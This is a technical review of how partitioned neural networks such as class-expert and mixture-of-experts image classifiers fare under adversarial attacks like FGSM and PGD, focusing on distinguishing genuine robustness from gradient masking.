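# Partitioned Neural Networks and Adversarial Attacks: Telling Real Robustness from Masked Gradients

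## Partitioned networks and the attacks used to test them

A partitioned neural network divides its units, inputs or decisions among parts that stay wholly or partly separate. A part may deal with one class of object, see one patch of the image, or receive only the inputs that a selecting component sends it. Engineers build such networks to save computation, to make decisions easier to trace and to keep new learning from overwriting old. Some also expect a divided network to be harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to its input. Divided networks often score well on standard tests of this robustness. A good score can mean either that few harmful changes exist or that the test failed to find them.

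### Adversarial examples and threat models

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each possible class; the class with the highest score is its prediction. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make the prediction wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier, by shifting pixel values no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

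Their explanation of why so little is enough starts from a single linear unit, which multiplies an input x by a weight vector w and adds up the results. Suppose the attacker adds a perturbation η in which every entry has size ε and the same sign as the corresponding weight. If w has n entries of average magnitude m, the unit's output rises by

$$w^{\top}\eta = \varepsilon m n .$$

Each pixel changes by at most ε, but the total effect on the output grows with the number of pixels. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 input values, so at ε = 8/255 the output shifts by about 96 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size has no such effect because its contributions cancel on average. Adversarial perturbations are therefore rare among all small changes, and an attacker has to search for them.

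What the attacker may do is the business of the threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe it as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In most of the work on partitioned networks the goal is any wrong answer at all (an untargeted attack). The capability is a perturbation δ whose largest entry stays within a budget ε:

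$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

In this ℓ∞ threat model, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, ε is usually 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Values of 0.1 and above are common for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are nearly pure black and white. The standard assumption is white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. Carlini and colleagues take this assumption from cryptography, where a system that depends on keeping its design secret counts as insecure. They also concede that the ℓ∞ model matches real threats poorly. It is still useful because it is precise, and because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

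Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, so one harmful δ is enough to remove an image from the count. The two can be very far apart. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that a conventional network on CIFAR-10 has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy is an average over a test set, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that even a figure of 90% gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack.

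### FGSM and PGD

No one can check every perturbation in the budget, so evaluators search. The usual guide is the gradient of the loss. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with weights θ does on input x with true label y, and its gradient with respect to x shows, pixel by pixel, which way to move to make the network do worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step of full size in that direction:

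$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

For logistic regression, a linear classifier of two classes, this is the most damaging perturbation the budget allows. In their test on handwritten 3s and 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. For a deep network the formula is only an approximation, because the gradient at x describes the loss close to x, and the loss may change differently near the edge of the budget. Carlini and colleagues note that the method was meant to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks, not as a serious test of a defence, and advise against relying on it alone.

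Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single leap with many small steps and computes a fresh gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit. Although PGD stands for projected gradient descent, the attack increases the loss, by descending on its negative. Three settings determine how thoroughly PGD searches.

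The step size, α, determines how finely PGD explores the budget. A common choice is α = ε/4, at which a pixel needs four steps to move from its original value to the edge of the budget and eight to cross from one edge to the other. With a fixed step size, PGD can also get stuck in a loop. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) observed PGD moving between the same two or more points on the boundary of the budget. Once it returns to a point it has visited, it repeats the same loop, so further steps are wasted.

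On each of twelve defended models, Doldo and colleagues found that PGD took a median of two or three steps to misclassify the images it succeeded on, but that some images took thousands. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the result is stable. One CIFAR-10 model that Doldo and colleagues tested passes this check. Its robust accuracy was 62.02% with a limit of 500 steps and 62.01% with 1,000, a difference of one image in ten thousand.

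Random restarts guard against an unlucky starting point. The attacker starts from several random positions within the perturbation budget and counts the attack on an image as successful if any run succeeds. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a typical recent protocol of 20 steps, α = ε/4 and three random starts, and keeps the worst result for each image. Carlini and colleagues say that at least ten starts are effective.

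The case for trusting PGD rests largely on an experiment by Mądry and colleagues. For each of several images, they ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points and recorded the final loss. The runs ended at many widely separated points, but the losses were nearly equal, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and called PGD a universal "first-order adversary". They also acknowledged that there might be isolated points of much higher loss that gradient-based attacks would not find. Later evidence from conventional defences has supported the conjecture. Doldo and colleagues compared plain PGD with the figures on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses a set of several attacks and requires more computation. The results agreed to within 1 percentage point on all but one of the ImageNet models, within 3 points on CIFAR-10 and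 within 7 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

None of this automatically applies to a partitioned network, because partitioning changes the architecture. Carlini and colleagues warn that the common attacks were built for standard networks, and that any defence that changes the architecture is likely to change how well those attacks work.

### What an attack result can establish

A successful attack proves that the network can be fooled on the image in question, because anyone can feed it the altered image and see the wrong answer. A failed attack shows only that one search, with its particular settings, found no such image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, conclude that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none can. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026)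 makes the same point about text classifiers and recommends that researchers publish failed attacks together with the search procedure they used, since the failure means little without it.

Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Another search may find more adversarial examples, and nothing can un-find the ones already known. A certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction for a given image, works from the other side:

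$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

The upper bound from an attack and the lower bound from a verifier can both be loose. The CIFAR-10 model that scored 62.02% under PGD scored 69.35% in the same experiments under Auto-PGD, a variant that adjusts its own step size. Both numbers are valid upper bounds, but only the lower one is useful once both are known. For the lower bound, *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) observes that a verifier that uses crude approximations will fail to certify some robust images. A wide gap between the two bounds may therefore come from a weak attack or a weak proof, and the gap alone is not enough to determine which.

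Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients do not guide an attack to harmful perturbations that exist. The loss surface around the image may be flat, jagged or sloped the wrong way, and the cause can be randomness or a component without a usable derivative. FGSM and PGD then fail because they have no useful direction to follow, although there may be as many adversarial examples as before. Masking can be unintentional. Carlini and colleagues cite weak forms of adversarial training (training on attacked images) that make a network look nearly perfect against FGSM only because the gradient near each image no longer points in a useful direction. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attack, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the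 other partially.

### Four ways of dividing a network

Designers have divided networks along several lines, and the line they choose decides what an attacker has to overcome.

Division by class gives each class its own expert, that is, a part of the network reserved for one job. If φ(x) stands for the features that some shared early layers extract from the image, the score of class k is

$$z_k(x) = h_k(\varphi(x)),$$

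where h_k is the expert for class k and has no connection to the others. Each expert answers a yes-or-no question about its own class, and the most confident yes wins.

In division by routing, an expert can contribute to the scores of all classes, and a router decides how much each expert counts for a given input:

$$f(x) = \sum_i g_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

The router sets the weights g_i(x). Soft routing gives every expert some weight, while hard routing sets most weights to exactly zero, so only a few experts run. A network with a router and experts is usually called a mixture of experts. *Robust Experts* (Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues, 2025) replaces selected layers or blocks of a standard image network with sets of experts. The mixture is sparse, meaning that only some experts run for each input. *Divided We Fall* (2025) proposes a mixture with soft routing as a defence in its own right. A router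 gives the attacker a second target, because a perturbation can either mislead an expert or send the input to the wrong one.

Some partitioned networks divide the input by region or feature, so each submodel receives only part of it. For example, each submodel might receive a different vertical strip of the image, with the prediction decided by vote. If an attacker can alter only a small patch, most submodels still receive clean input, which makes certain proofs of robustness possible. An ℓ∞ attacker can alter every pixel and therefore affect every submodel at once.

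The fourth arrangement sends the whole input down several parallel pathways and combines their outputs by a fixed rule, most simply the average

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} f_j(x).$$

Ordinary ensembles of separately trained networks belong here. No router chooses among the pathways, and each could do the whole task alone. Ensembles are used in the hope that their networks make different mistakes, so that a perturbation that fools one doesn't fool the others.

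Real designs mix these types. For example, experts for separate classes also run in parallel, and many routed networks share their early layers. The amount of sharing matters for security because a perturbation that corrupts a shared layer can disrupt every part that depends on it at once.

### An example of division by class

*The Neural Division of Labor* (Bazhenov, Grubas and Putkaradze, 2026) presents the Decomposable Spiking Neural Network, inspired by the separate, hard-wired pathways of insect brains. In a spiking network, each unit accumulates input over time and emits a discrete pulse when the total crosses a threshold. The network begins with shared convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns. The next two hidden layers are divided into one block, or expert, per class. Each expert feeds a single output unit, and all weights between experts are zero. On MNIST, each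 expert has 64 units in its first hidden layer and 32 in its second; on CIFAR-10, it has five in each.

There is no router. Every expert receives the features of every image, and training teaches the wrong ones to stay quiet. For each training image, let S_true be the total activity in the expert for the correct class and S_false the activity in all the others. The loss, which Bazhenov and colleagues call Push-Pull, is

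$$\mathcal{L} = \log(S_{\text{true}} + S_{\text{false}}) - \log S_{\text{true}},$$

summed over the training set. It approaches zero as the activity outside the correct expert dies away. Training takes place in a conventional, differentiable network with a steep sigmoid curve in place of the threshold. Bazhenov and colleagues then copy the weights into the spiking version, run it for 100 time steps and take the output unit with the most pulses as the answer.

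The division costs almost nothing in clean accuracy. The network with isolated experts reaches 98.15% on MNIST and 82.74% on CIFAR-10, against 98.18% and 82.82% for an undivided network with a conventional loss. (A third version, fully connected but with the Push-Pull loss, reaches 83.27% on CIFAR-10. The paper's introduction mentions about 66% for that dataset, which does not fit its own tables.)

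The paper reports no tests with FGSM, PGD or any other adversarial attack, so it offers no evidence on adversarial robustness. The "robust" in its subtitle refers mainly to resistance to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old skills as it learns new ones. When Bazhenov and colleagues taught the network some of the MNIST digits first and the rest later, with the weights of the earlier experts frozen, it kept an accuracy of 80–90%, while the conventional network fell to 20–30%. That is a real advantage, but it does not show that the network can withstand adversarial examples, which change the input rather than the weights.

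There are reasons for caution in the architecture. All ten experts read the same features, so a perturbation that distorts those features affects every expert, and an attacker can lower the correct expert's output and raise a wrong one's with a single change. On CIFAR-10, isolating the experts also removes few of the network's weights. With five units per layer in each expert, it removes about 2,700 of roughly 352,000, or less than 1%. On MNIST, where the experts are larger, it removes about 41%.

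The spiking threshold makes the missing test easy to get wrong. The derivative of a step function is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. PGD applied to the spiking version with exact derivatives would therefore get a gradient of zero and stay at its starting point. The measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be close to the clean 82.74%, no matter how many adversarial examples the network has.

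### Two readings of a high PGD score

Most cases are less clear than a gradient of exactly zero. Suppose a partitioned network keeps 60% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255, while an undivided network of similar size, trained on the same data with the same method, keeps 40%. Suppose also that both attacks ran properly and converged.

One possible explanation is that partitioning has made the network more robust. Harmful perturbations within the budget would then no longer exist for the extra 20% of images, perhaps because the separate parts respond less sharply to small changes or fail in different directions. If so, other attacks should find little that PGD missed, including gradient-free attacks, adversarial examples transferred from a similar unpartitioned network, and an adaptive attack designed for this particular partition.

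The other possible explanation is that adversarial perturbations still exist, but partitioning the network has made the gradient less useful for finding them. A router that switches abruptly or an expert whose output has gone flat could cause this. If so, a different search on the same network with the same budget should find adversarial examples for many of the images on which PGD failed, and the 60% accuracy should fall towards 40% or below.

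*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) made this kind of comparison on classifiers that work by measuring similarity to known examples. It tested them with PGD and with SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes from the model's outputs instead of using its gradients. SPSA was weaker on nearly all the models, and the paper concludes from this that their gradients were not masked. One model, built on the Laplace kernel, did show masked gradients. This finding is firmer than the conclusion about the other models, since SPSA can fail to beat PGD even when gradients are masked, and it used only 16 random samples for most of its slope estimates.

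Both readings could also be partly right. If the best available attack reduced the partitioned network's accuracy to 50%, half of its apparent advantage would have been due to masking. A better attack might still remove the other half, and only a proof could rule that out. The undivided network's 40% is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, so a certified accuracy above 40% for the partitioned network, at the same budget and on the same images, would show that it is more robust, whatever attacks come later.

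## Theory: when dividing a network should make it less sensitive

Theoretical arguments for partitioning try to show that a divided network responds less strongly to small changes in its input. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a function's output can change as its input changes. If f has Lipschitz constant L, then for every input x and every perturbation δ,

$$|f(x+\delta) - f(x)| \le L\,\|\delta\|_2 ,$$

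where ‖δ‖₂, the ℓ2 norm, is the ordinary straight-line length of the perturbation. For a classifier, the function that matters is the margin: the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. The network makes a mistake when the margin falls below zero, so an image with margin m is safe from every perturbation shorter than m/L. A smaller L helps only if the margin does not shrink with it. Halving all of a network's scores halves both and leaves every prediction as it was.

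### Sensitivity in a mixture of experts

A sparse mixture of experts adds parameters with little extra computation. Bubeck and Sellke proved that a function with P parameters that memorises N training examples of dimension D must have a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of √(ND/P). More parameters therefore make a less sensitive function possible, though the theorem does not guarantee that training will find one. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, examined when a mixture of experts can achieve this lower sensitivity.

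Their analysis uses soft routing. Let f_i(x) be the output of expert i and p_i(x) the weight that the router gives it. The router holds a learned vector s_i for each expert and computes the weights with a softmax, which turns the products s_i·x into positive numbers that add up to 1. If L_i is the Lipschitz constant of expert i, the slope of the whole mixture at x satisfies their Lemma 1:

$$\|\nabla f(x)\| \le \sum_i p_i(x)\,L_i \;+\; \Big\|\sum_i p_i(x)\,f_i(x)\,\big(s_i-\bar s(x)\big)\Big\| ,$$

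where s̄(x) is the weighted average of the router's vectors. The first term is the sensitivity of the experts themselves. The second is the sensitivity of the router: it measures how fast the output changes because weight moves from one expert to another.

To find out how far division can reduce the expert term, Puigcerver and colleagues simplified the problem. Each expert is a linear function w_i·x, fitted by least squares to its own share of the data, and the assignment of inputs to experts is fixed in advance. The Lipschitz constant of a linear function is the length of its weight vector. Suppose that there are two experts and that every input of one is at right angles to every input of the other. A dense model, which applies the same weights to all inputs, then has the weight vector w = w₁ + w₂, with length

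$$\|w\| = \sqrt{\|w_1\|^2+\|w_2\|^2}.$$

If each expert's vector has length 1, the dense model has a Lipschitz constant of 1.41 and the divided model has a constant of 1. With E such experts whose vectors have equal length, the divided model's constant is 1/√E times the dense model's. It is smaller because each expert can ignore directions that matter only to other groups of data. The dense model needs weights for every group, so an attacker can change its output for an input from one group by pushing that input in a direction that matters only to another.

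Real data will not separate so neatly. Theorem 1 in the paper allows for this by subtracting two error terms from each expert's contribution:

$$\|w\|^2 \ge \sum_i \Big[\|w_i\| - a\,\|X^\top y\| - b\sum_{j\ne i}\|X_j^\top y_j\|\Big]_+^2 .$$

Here X and y are the inputs and targets, X_j and y_j are those that go to expert j, and a bracket with a negative value counts as zero. The number a measures how poorly a set of orthogonal subspaces fits the experts' data, and b measures how much the data of different experts overlap. As either grows, the guaranteed advantage shrinks and can disappear.

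The dense model can also be less sensitive than either expert. If the second expert's inputs are the negatives of the first's and the targets are the same, the dense model's best weight vector is zero, so it gives the same output for every input and is useless.

### The cost of the router

For two experts, the router term in Lemma 1 reduces to

$$p_1(1-p_1)\,|f_1-f_2|\,\|s_1-s_2\| .$$

The router term is close to zero where one expert has nearly all the weight. On the boundary, where each has half, it equals ¼·|f₁−f₂|·‖s₁−s₂‖. If the outputs of the two experts of length 1 differ by 4 at some boundary point, and the difference between the router's vectors has length 10, the router term is ¼ × 4 × 10 = 10. The experts' own slopes can add or subtract at most 1, so the mixture's true slope there is between 9 and 11. The dense model's slope is 1.41 everywhere, so dividing it into experts with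 a slope of 1 gained only 0.41.

The steep region is narrow. Half a unit from the boundary, in the direction of the difference between the router's two vectors, the router term has dropped to about 0.27 if the experts still differ by 4. A sharper router makes the region narrower and steeper, but the change in output from crossing it stays near the difference between the experts. In the extreme case of hard routing, unless the experts agree at the boundary, the output jumps there and so has no finite Lipschitz constant.

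A robust mixture therefore needs experts that specialise on their own data but agree on inputs near the boundaries between them. Puigcerver and colleagues suspect that trained experts agree there, because attacks on their large vision model V-MoE often changed which experts were chosen without making V-MoE less accurate than a dense model under the same attack. Too much agreement wastes capacity, however, because identical experts amount to a dense model.

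The 1/√E result is narrower than it may look. It assumes linear experts, and because it also assumes fixed routing, it leaves out the router term altogether. No single proof in the paper covers both the gain and the cost. The result also concerns the ℓ2 norm, while most tests of partitioned networks limit the change to each pixel. On an image with 3,072 values, a budget of ε = 8/255 per value allows an ℓ2 change of up to

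$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74 .$$

This budget is more than three times the half unit that moved the mixture out of its steep region, so an attacker may be able to cross the boundary completely.

The advantage in ℓ2 may also grow or vanish when the limit applies to each pixel. An ℓ∞ attacker can change a linear output by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose an image has two pixels. If the experts have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), the dense model has weights (1, 1), and its sum of 2 is twice that of either expert. If the experts have weights (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the dense model has weights (1.41, 0). All three sums are then 1.41, so dividing the network gives no advantage. The ℓ2 advantage is the same in both cases because the experts' weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, but the ℓ∞ advantage depends on whether the experts use different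 pixels.

### Interference between features

Another argument for partitioning concerns how networks store information. Researchers often treat a feature, such as the presence of fur or wheels, as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, but then the directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is small for ordinary images because they activate few features at a time. An attacker can activate many at once, in combinations that natural images never produce. If this is a major cause of adversarial examples, giving each class its own units should remove some of them.

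Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the mechanism in a toy network. Its input consists of blocks of numbers, one block per class, and the correct answer is the class whose block has the largest sum. A linear encoder W_e squeezes the input into m dimensions, and each class c reads its score from there with a vector w_c. The ℓ2 perturbation that most raises the score of class b relative to class a is

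$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_b - w_a).$$

In the trained networks, the encoder represents evidence for a class in nearly the same direction as that class's vector. The attack therefore changes the inputs of a third class c in proportion to w_c·(w_b − w_a). This product is zero when w_c is at right angles to both w_a and w_b. When it is not zero, evidence for an unrelated class helps the attacker.

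The perturbations that PGD found closely matched the direction this formula predicts. Their average cosine similarity to it (1 means identical, 0 unrelated) was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, while random directions scored about zero. Robustness fell as more classes shared the same number of dimensions. In two dimensions, robust accuracy dropped from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight, and in five dimensions it dropped from 92.0% with five classes to 33.5% with twenty.

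Stevinson and colleagues also separated the features. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular class vectors, and 1,000 attempts produced no perturbation that changed the prediction without also changing the correct answer. In another experiment, they forced one class vector to stay perpendicular to the rest during training. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs. This directly tests separation by construction, but the test is easy because the toy inputs are already sorted by class. An image classifier has to extract its features from pixels that all classes share.

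The same paper's image experiments are less encouraging for partitioning. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with a bottleneck of 2 to 10 dimensions before the ten class scores. Widening the bottleneck to 10 dimensions reduced the average overlap between class vectors from 0.61 to 0.12, and the correlation between the interference pattern and the actual attacks fell from 0.89 to 0.16. But robust accuracy at ε = 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, while clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. The share of correctly classified images that survived the attack therefore fell from about 20% to 15%. Robust accuracy should have risen much more if interference at this layer were the main weakness. These results are consistent with the paper's claim that superposition is a sufficient cause of adversarial examples, not a necessary one.

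Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 units and reconstructs them. Sparser features lead to more superposition, so they trained 30 versions on data of varying sparsity and measured how much a small ℓ2 attack increased the reconstruction error. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but it dipped when the network paired features in exactly opposite directions, which suggests that the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition. They also tested the reverse direction and found that adversarial training reduced superposition, with about twice as much interference in the ordinary networks as in the adversarially trained ones.

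For a realistic network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes. Superposition cannot be measured directly in such a network, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild the activations from a small number of features. It rebuilt the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to rebuild, whether or not the features interfere less. The experiment compares networks that differ in robustness, but it doesn't test whether reducing superposition makes a network more robust, because they had no way to control superposition in a real network.

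The evidence for separating features by construction therefore comes from one toy model. Neither paper trained an image classifier with isolated experts, so any benefit for such a network is inferred. Even with perfect separation, an attacker could gain by changing two scores at once. Suppose one pixel direction lowers the true class's score at a rate of 1 and a perpendicular direction raises a rival class's score at the same rate. Moving along both at once reduces the margin at a rate of 1.41, although the two scores do not interfere.

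### The shared front end

When two class experts h_a and h_b read the same shared features φ(x), the gradient of the difference between their scores is

$$\nabla_x\,(z_b - z_a) = J_\varphi(x)^{\top}\big(\nabla h_b - \nabla h_a\big),$$

where J_φ is the matrix of derivatives of the shared layers. Cutting every connection between the experts leaves J_φ unchanged. If a small perturbation can make the shared features of a cat look like those of a dog, no arrangement of the later layers can recover the difference.

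Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much the early layers matter to robustness in ordinary convolutional networks. They split each network into six modules, froze some and retrained the rest. On CIFAR-10, adversarially retraining the early modules of a conventionally trained network made it robust, but retraining only the late ones did not. Conversely, conventionally retraining the first two modules of a robust network removed its robustness and barely affected its clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the middle modules mattered too.

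The attack was PGD with 200 steps and a single start, so the failures of late retraining are stronger evidence than the successes of early retraining, which a stronger attack might overturn. None of these networks was partitioned, but experts on top of a frozen, conventionally trained front end are in much the same position as the retrained late modules.

A robust front end may not be enough either. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness*, Craig, Andle and colleagues (2023) call an early part of a network semirobust if some function of its output still agrees with the true label, on average, under the worst allowed perturbation. They prove that the later layers inherit this property if each layer shares enough information with the one before it, even under attack, and improves on the previous layer's agreement with the label by at least 1. If labels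 and outputs are both −1 or +1, agreement cannot exceed 1, so no layer can meet the second condition when the front end's agreement is already positive. The theorem can therefore apply only if the layers produce scores that keep growing. It supports protecting the front end first, but it offers little assurance about any particular set of experts.

### Bounds for models built from separate recognisers

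Some designs share no layers at all. A neural probabilistic circuit first recognises attributes of the image, such as the colour, shape and symbol of a traffic sign. A fixed probability model, the circuit, then combines them into a class. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, bound the sensitivity of the whole by that of its recognisers. Let Δ be the largest shift that an attacker can cause in the class probabilities, averaged over images, and Δ_k the corresponding shift for attribute k. If the attributes are independent of one another given the image, then

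$$\Delta \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta_k .$$

The circuit adds no vulnerability because passing two probability distributions through the same fixed model cannot move them further apart. If an attacker can shift each of three recognisers by at most 0.05, the class probabilities shift by at most 0.15. With twenty recognisers, the bound reaches 1, which is the largest shift possible, so it no longer guarantees any robustness. The bound is an upper limit, so the full system can be more robust than the sum suggests.

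Chen and Zhao group combinations of attributes by class, so that a few wrong attributes still lead to the right answer. If any two classes differ in at least d attributes, the design is meant to tolerate errors in ⌊(d−1)/2⌋ of them, as an error-correcting code does. They tested it on a task of adding five handwritten digits, where d = 5 and the tolerance is two. Under a PGD attack on one digit with a budget of 0.11, the original design's accuracy fell below 40%, while the new design's stayed above 80%. The attack targeted the recognition of the digit, so one aimed at the final sum might do more damage.

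The advantage shrank on traffic signs, where the design tolerates only one wrong attribute. Each attribute had its own small network, but attacking one attribute also made the networks for the others fail. Chen and Zhao put this down to coincidences in the training data. For instance, diamond-shaped signs in their dataset are always white, so a network meant to judge colour can learn to rely on shape. Adversarial training reduced the effect. Networks with separate weights can therefore still fail together, because they can learn to rely on the same cues when they train on the same images.

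### Partitions that give the attacker more access

Dividing a model can also expose its intermediate states to attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Partitioned Quantum Classifiers* (Kananian and Jacobsen, 2025) studies classifiers that run on quantum computers. Current machines hold few quantum bits, so engineers may cut a large circuit into fragments, run them separately and combine the results. In the method the paper examines, each cut requires measuring the output of one fragment and preparing new states for the next. An attacker who tampers with those states in a consistent way in effect inserts an extra operation into the middle of the classifier.

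Kananian and Jacobsen's Theorem 6.1 shows that inserted operations change the probability of any class by at most the sum of the d_i, where d_i is the distance between the i-th inserted operation and one that does nothing. Three insertions, each at a distance of 0.05, can therefore shift it by no more than 0.15. In simulations on small image tasks, an operation in the middle of the circuit sometimes caused more errors than one of equal strength at the input. More cuts also give the attacker more places to act, although a single insertion often did more harm than three with the same total strength. Kananian and Jacobsen inserted the operations directly instead of cutting circuits, which gives the same result under ideal conditions.

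This threat model differs from one in which the attacker changes only pixels. An ideal cut leaves the classifier's function unchanged, so it neither helps nor hinders an attacker who can change only the input. The added risk would matter for an ordinary partitioned network if its experts ran on separate machines and an attacker could alter the data sent between them.

### Predictions that an experiment could check

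According to the analysis of mixtures, among mixtures with the same number and size of experts, those whose experts' data overlap less should be less sensitive. Within one mixture, the network should tend to be easiest to fool on images near a routing boundary where the experts disagree. To test this, an experimenter could compute p₁(1−p₁)·|f₁−f₂|·‖s₁−s₂‖ for the two leading experts on each image and compare it with the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Training the experts to agree at the boundary should make the network harder to fool on those images.

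If the shared front end is the main weakness, robustness should improve as the division moves closer to the input. Testing this would require networks of equal size and similar clean accuracy that split at different depths, including one with no shared layers. If they were all equally robust, a more likely explanation for the weakness would be that the experts had learned the same fragile cues from the data, as the traffic-sign recognisers did.

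The spiking network of Bazhenov and colleagues would suit a test of isolated class experts because they already trained the necessary controls. Comparing its divided and undivided versions that use the Push-Pull loss would separate the effect of division from that of the loss. Any effect should be clearer on MNIST, where isolation removes a far larger share of the weights than on CIFAR-10. A higher PGD score alone would not confirm any of these predictions.

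## How a partition can mislead a gradient attack

Partitioning can mask a network's gradients without removing any of its mistakes. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by a defence's design, and they distinguish three forms: shattered gradients, which are missing or incorrect; stochastic gradients, which vary randomly between runs; and vanishing or exploding gradients, which are too small or too large to use. Common features of partitioned networks can produce all three.

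### Hard routing

A hard router's choice of experts, like a spiking threshold, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the choice. The gradient that reaches the input therefore reflects only the experts that ran, not how another expert would classify a slightly different image.

Engineers face the same gap when they train a router. According to *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026), a common approximation passes gradients only through the selected experts. The alternative is a straight-through estimator, which uses the hard selection in the forward pass but treats it as an identity function in the backward pass, so that gradients reach the routing weights of all experts. *ProbMoE* (2026) describes DenseMixer, a training method of this kind that leaves routing unchanged at inference. Two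 evaluators could therefore run PGD on identical networks and get different results if their code computes the backward pass differently.

A soft backward pass does not guarantee a useful gradient either. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) presents a model that uses a hard operation in the forward pass and a soft one in the backward pass, and acknowledges that the mismatch between them obscures the gradient.

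Athalye and colleagues also count a fully differentiable network as a case of shattering if following its gradient does not lead to the highest loss within the budget.

### An example with two experts

Consider a network with a single input x and a hard router. Expert A handles inputs below 0.5 and expert B handles the rest. The network's margin is

$$m(x)=\begin{cases}1+x & \text{if } x<0.5\\ -1 & \text{if } x\ge 0.5.\end{cases}$$

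The clean input is 0.2 and ε is 0.5, so the attacker can choose any x from −0.3 to 0.7. At 0.2 the margin is 1.2 and its slope is +1, so PGD lowers the margin by moving left until it reaches −0.3, and it stays there. FGSM reaches the same point in one step. The margin at −0.3 is 0.7, so both attacks fail, even though the network misclassifies every input from 0.5 to 0.7.

Running PGD longer would not help, because every step from A's region goes left. The attack has converged, and the gradient it followed was correct at each point.

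If expert B's margin were +0.5 instead of −1, the lowest margin within the budget would be 0.5, and the network would be truly robust at this input. PGD from the clean input would still take the same path, end at −0.3 and give a margin of 0.7. It never runs expert B, so its result cannot depend on whether B is right.

Real mixtures can contain experts like B. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports that a mixture loses robustness when its router sends an input to a weaker expert. As a remedy, it proposes training the expert with the second-highest routing weight to give similar outputs for clean and attacked images.

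*Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) attacked an adversarially trained video classifier whose router picks one expert per input. The classifier kept more than 42% robust accuracy when PGD targeted the router. A modified attack that steered inputs towards the least confident expert outperformed PGD by nearly 24%, so ordinary PGD had missed many harmful perturbations.

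### When a soft gate helps

A logistic gate replaces the abrupt switch with a gradual one. Let g(x) be the weight on expert B and k the steepness of the gate:

$$g(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-0.5)}},\qquad m(x)=(1-g)(1+x)-g .$$

With B's margin back at −1, the slope is

$$m'(x)=(1-g)-k\,g\,(1-g)(2+x).$$

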